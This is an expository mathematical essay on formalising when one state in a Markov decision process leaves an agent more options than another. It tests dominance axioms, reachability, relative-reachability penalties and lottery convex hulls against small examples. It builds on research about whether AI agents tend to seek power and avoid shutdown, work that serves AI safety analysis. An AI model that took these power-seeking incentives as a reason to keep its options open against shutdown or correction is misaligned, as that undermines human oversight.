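# Defining when one state's available futures contain another's

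## What does it mean for one state to leave an agent more options than another?

A dominance axiom for power requires that an agent have at least as much power in one situation as in another if it could do everything from the first that it could do from the second. For example, someone who owns a car and a bicycle is no worse placed to get to work than someone who owns only the bicycle. Economists use this kind of axiom to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, and researchers use it to study whether artificial agents would tend to seek power. Applying it requires deciding what counts as something an agent "could do". When actions have random results, there are several ways to define this, and they disagree even about very simple cases.

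### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. At each step, the agent takes an action and moves to a state drawn from that distribution, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be randomized, and it may depend on the past.

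Goals enter as reward functions. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. An agent that collects 1 at every step for ever, starting now, therefore has a total of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected total that any policy $\pi$ achieves from it:

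$$V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

Comparisons of power mostly do not fix a reward function, because they concern what the agent could do for a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Its measure, POWER, is optimal value averaged over a distribution of reward functions, excluding the current state's reward and rescaled.

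### Two doors and a shutdown state

A small example distinguishes most of the proposed definitions. In state $s$, the agent picks door A or door B. It lands in the room it picked with probability 0.9 and in the other room with probability 0.1. State $s'$ has the same two doors, but the agent lands in the room it picked with probability 0.8. Once the agent enters either room, it stays there.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward is 1 per step in room A and nothing anywhere else. The best policy from either state is to pick door A. Being in room A from the next step onwards is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, so the optimal value is $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ at $s$ and $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$ at $s'$. The same comparison works for any rewards $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ on the two rooms. Leaving out what the agent collects before it goes through a door, the advantage of $s$ over $s'$ is

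$$0.1 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times |R(A) - R(B)|,$$

which is never negative. No goal that concerns the rooms alone is better served from $s'$. If a definition of "more options" cannot put $s$ above $s'$, something is wrong with the definition.

We can now add a fifth state, shutdown, written $\varnothing$. Every action at $\varnothing$ leads back to it, and neither $s$ nor $s'$ leads to it. Most people would say that an agent at $s$ has more options than an agent at $\varnothing$. Turner and colleagues say the same of the shutdown state in their own example, because every policy followed from it produces the same future.

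This judgment is of a different kind, because the agent's only option at $\varnothing$ is to remain there forever, which it cannot do from $s$. Under a reward function that gives 1 per step in $\varnothing$ and nothing elsewhere, $\varnothing$ has an optimal value of 10 and $s$ has an optimal value of zero. Turner and colleagues note that, similarly, the shutdown state has the most POWER if the distribution puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down. So $s$ beats $s'$ for each individual goal about the rooms, but it beats $\varnothing$ only if one counts goals, or treats "staying in $\varnothing$" and "staying in room A" as the same sort of thing under different names. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from wanting a single relation to support both judgments.

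### The axiom and the case for it

Write $O(s)$ for the option set of $s$, meaning whatever a given definition counts as the futures available from $s$, and $P(s)$ for a numerical measure of power. The dominance axiom comes in two strengths:

- weak form: if $O(s')$ is a subset of $O(s)$, then $P(s') \le P(s)$;
- strict form: if $O(s')$ is a subset of $O(s)$ and the two sets differ, then $P(s') < P(s)$.

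The argument for the weak form is that an agent can ignore an option it has no use for. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), a paper on checking modular agents, gives a proof for an agent that maximises expected performance. Every policy available to the agent with fewer actions or less information is still available with more, so its best policy cannot be worse. The proof needs no other assumption about the goal, so it holds for each reward function and therefore for any average of them.

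Economists arrived at the weak form by studying preferences over menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who picks a menu (an "opportunity set") now and one object from it later, and who regards a menu as at least as good as each of its subsets. Kreps also allowed the union of two menus to be strictly better than either menu alone. Someone who already knew what she would pick would have no reason to strictly prefer the union, and his theorem represents the person as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. In an MDP, an average over reward functions represents that uncertainty. If the two rooms have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being stuck in one room is worth 1/2 per step on average, and a free choice between the rooms is worth 2/3.

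The strict form is more contentious. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu expect any sensible ranking of freedom to satisfy the weak form, but they report a dispute over whether every added option adds freedom regardless of its merits. They require only that every menu contain at least one option whose removal would reduce freedom, and they call such options essential. On one reading they discuss, an option is essential if it is best under at least one preference ordering that a reasonable person might hold.

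The two doors show why one might want the milder condition. Suppose $s$ has a third door that leads to either room with even odds. If the option set lists what each door does, it now has one more member, but the optimal value does not rise under any reward function. The new door is worth the average of the two rooms, while the better of the old doors leads to the better room with probability 0.9 and so is worth at least as much. Any measure of power based on optimal value therefore stays the same, which violates the strict axiom. Either the strict axiom is too strong or the third door should not count as a separate option, depending on how one defines the option set.

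Even the weak form can fail when the agent cannot ignore the options it does not choose. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a decision-maker whom others judge against the acts that were available. Adding a tempting act can do harm by raising the benchmark. The paper's central axiom favours adding acts only when they are dominated, since the decision-maker can choose them without facing a harsher benchmark.

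An agent that chooses partly at random is another exception, and a more important one for reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward. Its standard model of noisy choice is the softmax policy, which picks an action of value $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable preference for better actions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that adding an option can lower the expected value for such an agent. If $\beta = 1$ and the only action is worth 1, adding an action worth 0 lowers the expected value from 1 to 0.73, because the agent now picks the better action only 73% of the time. Pitis rules this out with an axiom that improving an action never lowers the value of the menu, the set of available actions. Removing an action amounts to making it infinitely bad, so the axiom implies that a menu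 is worth at least as much as any of its submenus, which Pitis calls menu monotonicity. Together with the paper's other axioms, this axiom yields the familiar "entropy bonus", an added term that grows as the agent spreads its choices more evenly. With the bonus, the two-action menu is worth $\log(e^1 + e^0) \approx 1.31$, which is more than the single action's value of 1.

### From menus to states

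Menu monotonicity compares a menu of actions with a smaller menu made by removing some of them. Every action on the smaller menu is also on the larger one, so "subset" needs no special definition. Two states have no shared list of this kind. Door A at $s$ and door A at $s'$ have different effects, so we need to define when a future available from one state is also available from the other.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, describes Turner and colleagues' framework using visit distributions. A visit distribution is the vector of expected discounted visits to each state when an agent starts in a given state and follows a given policy. $F(s)$ is the set of these vectors available from $s$. On this account, $s$ gives an agent more options than $s'$ if $F(s)$ contains $F(s')$ or a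 copy of it with the states relabelled.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a variant of $F(s)$ that also records the agent's actions. In Oberman's second description of the order, one state is at least as powerful as another when no utility function has a higher optimal value at the other. Oberman deliberately leaves the order partial, since a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have an advantage that the other lacks. All measures that respect the order rank the pairs it covers in the same way, but they can rank the remaining pairs differently. For measuring how much power a human loses to an advisor, Oberman adds four conditions. The measure should not depend on a distribution over reward functions, should track steering and not luck, should be zero when the advisor's messages have no effect, and should allow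 one to express the loss as a single number.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares sets of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One situation confers at least as much power as another if every lottery available in the second is also available in the first. Surviving therefore confers at least as much power as being destroyed, assuming that a surviving agent could get the destroyed agent's only lottery by doing nothing. The paper acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised, and the assumption fails in the two-door example because $s$ offers no way of matching $\varnothing$. Another family of axioms considers each goal separately. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, require a person's power to increase strictly with the attainability of each possible goal. They add a requirement that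 *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) restates as a preference for reliable over uncertain attainment.

### Two ways to empty the axiom

A dominance axiom is a conditional, and a poor definition of containment can spoil it from either end.

Suppose first that a state's option set is the set of complete histories that can unfold from it, with each history starting at the current state. Two distinct states in any MDP then share no histories, so neither option set contains the other. The dominance axiom therefore applies only when a state is compared with itself. Satisfying dominance under this definition is uninformative because every measure does so, including one that ranks states alphabetically and one that gives the most power to shutdown.

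The histories are an extreme case, but milder versions occur in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so an agent will rarely if ever face two options that can be ranked by inclusion. The economics paper *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) finds comparison by inclusion very compelling where it applies, but also notes that it seldom does. It proposes counting the options on a menu instead, which raises other difficulties.

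Definitions at the other extreme relate too many pairs of states. One such definition takes the option set to be every room the agent has a nonzero probability of ending up in. This set contains both rooms from $s$ and from $s'$, so the weak axiom applies in both directions and requires $P(s) = P(s')$. If the 0.8 were lowered to 0.5, the axiom would absurdly require an agent whose choice of door makes no difference to have as much power as one that reaches its chosen room nine times in ten. With independent uniform rewards on the rooms, POWER is about 0.63 at $s$, 0.60 at $s'$ and 0.50 at the state where the choice of door makes no difference. Under this definition, those sensible values violate the dominance axiom, while a measure that gave all three states the same value would satisfy it.

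An axiom that rules out the good measures is worse than one that every measure satisfies, because it looks like a substantive result. The second kind does little harm beyond wasting the effort of a proof.

### Seven tests for a definition of containment

1. The relation should be transitive. Plain set inclusion always is, but a relation that counts options or relabels states need not be. Puppe and Xu study a rule that pools two menus, finds the essential options in the pool and favours the menu that holds more of them. In their counterexample there are six options, and the presence of $x$ makes $y$, $z$ and $w$ inessential. Then $\{y,z,w\}$ beats $\{u,v\}$ by three to two, $\{u,v\}$ beats $\{x\}$ by two to one, and $\{x\}$ beats $\{y,z,w\}$ by one to nothing. No numerical measure can respect a strict ranking that runs in a circle.

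2. It should rank some distinct states. Placing $s$ above $s'$ is the least one can ask.

3. No admitted goal should be better served from the lower-ranked state. If a relation meets this condition, any average of optimal value over the admitted goals obeys the weak axiom automatically. A good deal hangs on the word "admitted". A reward for being in $s'$ itself is better served from $s'$, although it has nothing to do with what the agent can bring about there, and admitting it would make $s$ and $s'$ incomparable. POWER leaves out the reward of the current state for this reason.

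4. Mere duplication of states should not move a state up the ranking. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states with no exit, each one step from all the others and each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems of Turner and colleagues imply that entering it tends to be optimal, compared with entering the parts of the environment that offer real choices. One can accept this, in which case power-seeking has an easy remedy, or one can reply that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to begin with. Economists met the same problem with menus. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no way of ranking menus except counting the options, a principle they themselves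 call naive, and *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) objects that diversity matters as well as number. Menu monotonicity is no protection here. With $\beta = 1$ and the entropy bonus, one action worth 1 gives a menu value of 1, and two identical copies of it give $1 + \log 2 \approx 1.69$. Pitis describes a related distortion in choice itself: a language model picks among ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, and softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases.

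5. The ranking should survive small changes in the probabilities. Suppose door A at $s'$ leads to room A with probability 0.901, while door B still leads to room B with probability 0.8. An agent that cares only about room A now does better from $s'$, by a thousandth. An agent that cares only about room B does better from $s$, by a tenth. Exact containment fails in both directions, and since people estimate transition probabilities from data, differences of a thousandth will be everywhere.

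6. It should cope with delay. Put a corridor in front of $s$, a state from which every action leads to $s$. The agent in the corridor can reach the same rooms with the same probabilities, one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 in room A, the optimal value is 8.1 at $s$ and 7.29 in the corridor, so the delay costs something. But if both rooms carry a reward of $-1$, the values are $-9$ and $-8.1$, and the corridor is the better place to be. A definition has to settle whether later counts as less, as the same, or as simply different. In their measure of human power, Heitzig and Potham settle part of this by axiom: discounting all of a person's capabilities by the same factor leaves the ordering of situations unchanged.

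7. Somebody has to be able to compute it. Even if a policy may only fix one action for each state, fifty states with two actions each give $2^{50}$ policies, more than a thousand million million, and policies that depend on the past or toss coins are infinite in number. The reward functions in the third test are infinite in number too. A definition phrased in terms of either needs some shortcut that decides containment without listing them.

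## Is comparing the sets of reachable states enough?

The simplest option set for a state is the set of states the agent might reach from it. Turner and colleagues define REACH$(s,a)$ as the states reachable with positive probability after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The union of these sets over all actions is $\text{Reach}(s)$, the states the agent could enter under some policy. It includes $s$ itself only if the agent can stay there or come back. State $u$ then leaves at least as many options as state $v$ if $\text{Reach}(u)$ contains $\text{Reach}(v)$. Turner and colleagues use REACH to check that two parts of an environment are separate, but they compare options through visit distributions instead of ranking states this way.

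### Worlds without chance

When every action has one certain result, comparing reachable sets works well. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two vases, in which the agent can break either vase but cannot mend one. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. With one broken, it can stay in that state or break the other vase. With both broken, it can only stay. Containment therefore ranks the state with two intact vases highest and the state with none lowest. It does not rank the two states with one intact vase against each other, which seems right, since each has an intact vase that the other lacks.

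In a finite world without randomness, if $\text{Reach}(u)$ contains $\text{Reach}(v)$, then it is also guaranteed that the best long-run average reward from $u$ is at least as high as from $v$, whatever the reward function. This is because some policy that maximises average reward from $v$ ends up repeating a fixed cycle of states, and an agent at $u$ can reach the same cycle and follow it.

The guarantee does not extend to discounted reward, because reachable sets don't record how many steps it takes to reach each state. If room A is one step from $v$ and ten steps from $u$, both sets contain it, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ a single reward of 1 for arriving there is worth 0.9 at $v$ and about 0.35 at $u$. This defect is mild compared with the problems that arise when actions have random results.

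### Luck counts as ability

Suppose an agent holds a raffle ticket with one chance in a million of winning, and the prize opens a hundred new rooms. The agent can reach the winning state, and from there everything that winning makes available. The weak axiom then requires the ticket-holder to have at least as much power as the winner.

The same thing happens in any MDP. If $v$ is in $\text{Reach}(u)$, then $\text{Reach}(u)$ contains $\text{Reach}(v)$, so a measure that obeys the weak axiom can never rise as the agent moves. This is reasonable in a deterministic MDP, at least for a patient agent, because an agent at $u$ can always go to $v$. But when transitions are random, it means that an agent's power can't increase even when it gets lucky.

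Now suppose that every action has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of sending the agent to a random state in the MDP. The agent can then reach every state from any state, even from shutdown, so every reachable set is the full set of states. Since these option sets all contain one another, the weak axiom requires power to be equal everywhere, and the strict axiom never applies.

The slip itself may hardly matter to the agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single slip lowers the agent's value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible gap between two optimal values. Adding up the possible slips with discounting and applying POWER's rescaling shows that POWER changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at any state. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.001, far less than the POWER gap of about 0.03 between $s$ and $s'$ in the two-door example.

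Slips also undermine one of the results that Turner and colleagues need REACH for. They prove that if one action keeps more options open than another, it tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the other action. If every action can slip to any state, this condition never holds, because the agent could always slip back to its current state.

### What the transition graph can settle

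A good reason to ignore the size of probabilities is that people often do not know them. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) points out that answers which depend only on whether a probability is 0 or 1 are more robust to errors in the transition probabilities. Formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically, uses both comparisons with 0 and comparisons with 1. For example, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which concerns MDPs with unknown probabilities, distinguishes positive reachability (a probability above 0) from almost-sure reachability (a probability of 1).

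Le Roux and Pérez (2017), in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, use a stricter comparison on the same graph. They fix a set of target states and call $u$ "never worse" than $v$ if the best chance of reaching the target from $u$ is at least as high as from $v$ for every choice of positive probabilities on the arrows. In their opening example, an agent at either of two states can make sure of reaching either of two destinations, though it needs a different strategy in each case. The two states are equally good whatever the probabilities are, so nobody needs to estimate the probabilities to compare them.

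This relation distinguishes luck from ability, but it cannot put $s$ above $s'$ in the two-door example. The arrows from the two states look the same, and one could as easily write 0.9 on the doors at $s'$ and 0.8 on those at $s$. If the target is room A, the relation therefore holds in neither direction. Le Roux and Pérez also show that deciding whether the relation holds is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. When the probabilities are known, solving a linear program gives the best chance of reaching a target, and this takes only polynomial time. It seems better to use the probabilities where they are available.

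### Requiring a minimum probability

One option is to count a state as reachable only if some policy reaches it with probability at least $p$. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a closely related idea. For each time step, it collects the states that no policy reaches with probability above a threshold $r$, and redirects all transitions into those states to a single absorbing state. As $r$ increases from 0 to 1, the collection changes only at certain critical values, and it takes at most $SH + 1$ different forms, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of time steps.

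A threshold $p$ excludes the raffle ticket and the tiny slips. It can also put $s$ above $s'$, but only if $0.8 < p \le 0.9$. With a lower threshold, both rooms count as reachable from both states, and with a higher one, neither room counts as reachable from either state.

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose state $u$ has one action that reaches room A with probability 0.9 and another that reaches room B with probability 0.3. State $v$ also has one action for each room, but each succeeds with probability 0.6. A failed action leads to a dead end, which we leave out of the comparison.

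| Threshold $p$ | Rooms counted from $u$ | Rooms counted from $v$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 | A, B | A, B | equal |
| above 0.3, up to 0.6 | A | A, B | $v$ above $u$ |
| above 0.6, up to 0.9 | A | none | $u$ above $v$ |
| above 0.9 | none | none | equal |

The strict axiom requires $u$ to have more power than $v$ at $p = 0.8$ and less power than $v$ at $p = 0.5$, although the agent and the rooms are the same in both cases. Both rankings also fail the test that no goal should be better served from the lower-ranked state, because an agent that wants A should prefer $u$ and an agent that wants B should prefer $v$.

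One might still want a measure of power to rank this pair, and Heitzig and Potham have an axiom that would do so. Under this axiom, power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. If we take the best chances as capabilities, moving 0.3 from B to A turns $v$'s capabilities into $u$'s, so $u$ has more power. But this ranking requires a further judgment about how to weigh goals against each other, and dominance was supposed to cover the cases that need no such judgment.

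Requiring containment at every threshold removes the arbitrary choice of $p$. It leaves $u$ and $v$ unranked but still ranks $s$ above $s'$. A simpler way to state the same condition is that the best chance of reaching each room is at least as high from one state as from the other.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues developed a version of this comparison that also takes account of delay. They define the reachability of a state $z$ from $u$ as

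$$R(u;z) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(u;z)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(u;z)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $u$ to $z$. If the agent never arrives, the term is zero. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $R(u;z)$ approaches the highest probability of ever reaching $z$, which the paper calls undiscounted reachability.

The purpose was to discourage side effects, such as an agent breaking a vase because it stands on the shortest path across a room. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for how far the current state has departed from a baseline, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step. An obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna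 and colleagues instead average the loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(u;v) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z} \max\big(R(v;z) - R(u;z),\, 0\big),$$

where $u$ is the current state, $v$ is the baseline and $|S|$ is the number of states. In the two-vase example without discounting, breaking one vase loses two of the four states, so the penalty is 1/2. With discounting it is $(1+\gamma)/4$, slightly less, because one of the lost states was already a step away.

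In one of the small grid worlds used to test the penalties, the agent can reach its goal by pushing a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or by taking a slightly longer route that pushes the box to the side. Both moves are irreversible. Agents penalised for the difficulty of returning to the baseline pushed the box into the corner with every baseline tested, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

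The penalty is zero exactly when every state is at least as reachable from $u$ as from $v$, so it effectively defines a containment relation for ranking states. If we leave out the starting states themselves, this relation ranks $s$ above $s'$, because each room has a discounted reachability of 0.81 from $s$ and 0.72 from $s'$. It also ranks $s$ above the corridor in front of it, from which each room's discounted reachability is 0.729, so it always treats delay as a loss.

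The formula allows for random transitions, but the experiments provide little evidence about them. Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability by updating shortest paths between the states the agent had visited, a method that assumes a deterministic environment.

### An agent that wants "A or B"

Comparing one state at a time goes wrong when actions are random and a goal can be met in more than one way. Suppose the agent at $x$ has a single action, which leads to room A or room B with probability 1/2 each. At $y$ it has two actions. One leads to A or C and the other leads to B or C, again with probability 1/2 for each room. The agent stays in whichever room it enters.

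| Goal | Best chance from $x$ | Best chance from $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 |
| A or B | 1 | 1/2 |

For each room on its own, the chance of reaching it is at least as high from $y$ as from $x$, and it is higher for C. Discounting doesn't change this, because every room is one step away. But an agent whose goal is to reach either A or B always succeeds from $x$ and succeeds only half the time from $y$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 per step in A and B, the optimal value is 9 at $x$ and 4.5 at $y$.

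At $y$, the entries of 1/2 for A and B belong to different actions, and the agent can take only one of them, whereas at $x$ one action provides both. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) handles such conflicts with a Pareto curve, the set of combinations of probabilities in which none can be raised without lowering another. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024), the curve runs from (1/3, 1) to (2/3, 2/3) when the policy must also meet a further requirement. Taken separately, the two targets have best chances of 2/3 and 1, but no policy achieves both.

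Whether $y$ has more POWER than $x$ depends on the reward distribution. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 at $x$ and 7/12 at $y$, so the averages support the room-by-room ranking. But if A and B usually have high rewards and C usually has a low one, $x$ has more POWER, which would violate the weak axiom.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) relied on single-state goals again in a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their method rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, each represented as reaching one goal state. They expect that more complex tasks can often be broken down into these simple ones. For example, an agent that spares two vases can still do a task involving both. In a deterministic world the assumption also holds for "A or B", because an agent that can satisfy it can reach at least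 one of the two. When outcomes are random, an agent may be sure of satisfying "A or B" without being able to count on reaching either one in particular. They prove only for the deterministic case that their method avoids bad incentives to interfere with other agents, and they leave the stochastic case to future work.

The natural response is to compare sets of rooms as well as single rooms. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) defines an "alpha power" as a set of states such that some available action guarantees that the next state lies in it. The agent has the alpha power {A, B} at $x$ but not at $y$, so comparing alpha powers distinguishes these states. But alpha powers ignore how likely each outcome is. In the two-door example, the agent can guarantee only that it will end up in one of the two rooms, whether it starts from $s$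 or $s'$, so the comparison again treats the two states as equal.

Suppose, then, that we compare the best probability of reaching every possible set of rooms. This handles all the examples so far, at the price of checking $2^n$ sets when there are $n$ rooms. It still fails when an agent likes some rooms more than others. Change the example so that the single action at $x$ leads to A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, while the two actions at $y$ have these probabilities:

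| Action at $y$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

From $y$ the best chances are 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C, all above the 1/3 from $x$. The best chances for pairs are 0.7 for "A or B", 0.9 for "A or C" and 0.8 for "B or C", all above the 2/3 from $x$. So $y$ is better for every goal that the agent either fully achieves or fails to achieve. But suppose the agent values A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0. From $x$ it expects 0.5, and from $y$ it expects 0.45 whichever action it takes. To rule out such cases, a definition has to compare the whole probability distribution that each policy produces, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* does with its sets of lotteries.

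## What if options are probability distributions over outcomes?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree and treats the lotteries the agent can obtain as its options. The tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, at each choice node. Following a strategy from the start of the tree produces one lottery over outcomes, and the option set $\mathcal{L}(s)$ contains every lottery that some strategy available from $s$ produces.

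The two-door example is a small tree of this kind, with one choice, one chance event and a room that the agent never leaves. An agent that keeps moving and collecting rewards has no final outcome, so general MDPs need a different option set. Lottery sets also don't record when the agent has to make its choices. But they are a good place to start, because here containment and a state's usefulness for different goals turn out to be the same thing.

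### Mixing the two doors

At $s$, one door leads to room A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At $s'$, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If a state's option set lists only the distribution each door gives, the two sets share no elements, so neither state contains the other and the definition fails the easiest test.

The problem goes away once we allow the agent to choose at random. If an agent at $s$ picks door A with probability 0.875 and door B with probability 0.125, it reaches room A with probability

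$$0.875 \times 0.9 + 0.125 \times 0.1 = 0.8,$$

which is exactly what door A does at $s'$. Swapping the weights reproduces door B. By varying the weights, the agent can get any chance of room A between 0.1 and 0.9 from $s$, but only chances between 0.2 and 0.8 from $s'$. So $\mathcal{L}(s)$ strictly contains $\mathcal{L}(s')$.

The convex hull of a set of lotteries consists of those lotteries and all their mixtures. With two outcomes, the hull is a segment or a point. With three, the possible lotteries form a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and the hull of a finite set of lotteries is a polygon, segment or point within that triangle.

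An agent that maximises expected utility loses nothing if it cannot randomise, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its ingredients and so is never higher than the best of them. We can therefore compare hulls whether or not such an agent can randomise. Randomising does matter to an agent that cares about the odds themselves, such as someone who wants to give two people an equal chance of a prize they cannot share. If that agent cannot randomise, it cannot get even odds from $s$.

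### Containment and expected utility

Let $K$ and $K'$ be finite sets of lotteries over the same outcomes, and write $u \cdot \ell$ for the expected utility of lottery $\ell$ under the utility function $u$. Then

$$\mathrm{co}(K') \subseteq \mathrm{co}(K) \iff \max_{\ell \in K'} u\cdot\ell \;\le\; \max_{\ell \in K} u\cdot\ell \;\text{ for every } u,$$

where $\mathrm{co}$ stands for the convex hull. In words, one hull contains another exactly when no utility function does better with the second set.

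The left-to-right direction follows from the point about averages. If every lottery in $K'$ is a mixture of lotteries in $K$, then no lottery in $K'$ has higher expected utility than the best lottery in $K$.

For the other direction, suppose that some lottery $\ell'$ in $K'$ lies outside the hull of $K$. We need a utility function that gives $\ell'$ a higher expected utility than everything in $K$. Let $q$ be the point of the hull closest to $\ell'$, and take $u = \ell' - q$, so that an outcome has positive utility if $\ell'$ makes it more likely than $q$ does. For any $\ell$ in the hull, $u \cdot (\ell - q)$ cannot be positive, because otherwise moving a little from $q$ towards $\ell$ would get closer to $\ell'$. So every lottery in the hull has expected utility at most $u \cdot q$. But $u \cdot \ell'$ exceeds $u \cdot q$ by $|u|^2$, which is positive.

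The proof constructs a specific utility function, which we can compute for the last example of the previous section. State $x$ gave rooms A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and the two actions at $y$ gave (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The closest mixture available at $y$ is about (0.283, 0.333, 0.383). Subtracting it from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) leaves (0.05, 0, −0.05). Shifting and rescaling these numbers, which doesn't affect any comparison between lotteries, gives utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0, the same utilities for which $x$ turned out to be better than $y$.

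The theorem also applies to the third door at $s$, which led to either room with even odds. That lottery is a mixture of the other two, so the hull stays the same and the strict axiom no longer requires the door to add power. One can check containment in general by testing whether each lottery in $K'$ is a mixture of lotteries in $K$. Each test is a linear program, but a large decision tree may have very many strategies to test.

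### The same order among communication channels

Information theorists know this result in a different form. A communication channel takes an input symbol and produces an output symbol at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. If the inputs are actions and the outputs are outcomes, a state where the agent makes a single choice is a channel.

Shannon introduced an ordering of channels in 1958. Nasser (2017) describes it in *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels*: one channel contains another if the sender and receiver can use the first to simulate the second. The sender may choose inputs at random, and the receiver may interpret outputs at random. They may also share the randomness, which allows mixtures of such simulations. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) shows that the order without mixtures does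 not match a natural notion of how useful a channel is for decisions, and therefore characterises the order with mixtures.

Shannon's ordering is too permissive for comparing power because it lets the receiver reinterpret the outputs. Under this ordering, a choice between rooms A and B contains a choice between rooms C and D, since the receiver can read "A" as "C" and "B" as "D". But relabeling the rooms doesn't help an agent that wants to be in room C.

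A narrower ordering allows only the sender to randomise. In *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, Nasser (2017) calls channel A input-degraded from channel B if the sender can simulate A by randomising the input to B. Nasser proves that this is possible exactly when the convex hull of B's output distributions contains the convex hull of A's.

Nasser also characterises input-degradation in terms of games. A player sees a symbol $z$ and chooses an input, the channel produces an output $y$, and the player receives a payoff that depends on $z$ and $y$. One channel is input-degraded from another exactly when, for every such game, the best average payoff over all the symbols is no higher with the first channel. If $z$ is the agent's goal, this average is the optimal utility averaged over a finite list of goals, which is the same kind of quantity as POWER. So containment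 of hulls is sufficient for all such averages to agree on a ranking, and also necessary, because when it fails, some list of goals reverses the ranking.

### Agents with unknown goals

Tarsney uses containment to predict the choices of an agent whose goals we know nothing about. He considers an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random from a distribution. He assumes that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, gives positive probability to the neighbourhood of every possible utility function, and gives zero probability to functions that value all outcomes equally. The agent breaks ties between options at random.

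His first proposition is that if $\mathcal{L}(s)$ strictly contains $\mathcal{L}(s')$, such an agent is more likely to choose $s$ than $s'$. The proof starts with a lottery available only from $s$. As in the theorem above, some utility function gives this lottery a higher expected utility than everything available from $s'$, by some margin $\delta$. If we change the utility of each outcome by less than $\delta/2$, the lottery still has the higher expected utility, so $s$ is strictly better than $s'$ for a neighbourhood of utility functions. That neighbourhood has positive probability, and $s'$ is not strictly better than $s$ for any utility function.

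If the distribution covers every utility function, moving from $s'$ to $s$ never lowers the optimal utility and raises it for a set of utility functions with positive probability, so the average rises. Under this definition of containment, average optimal utility therefore satisfies both the weak and the strict dominance axioms.

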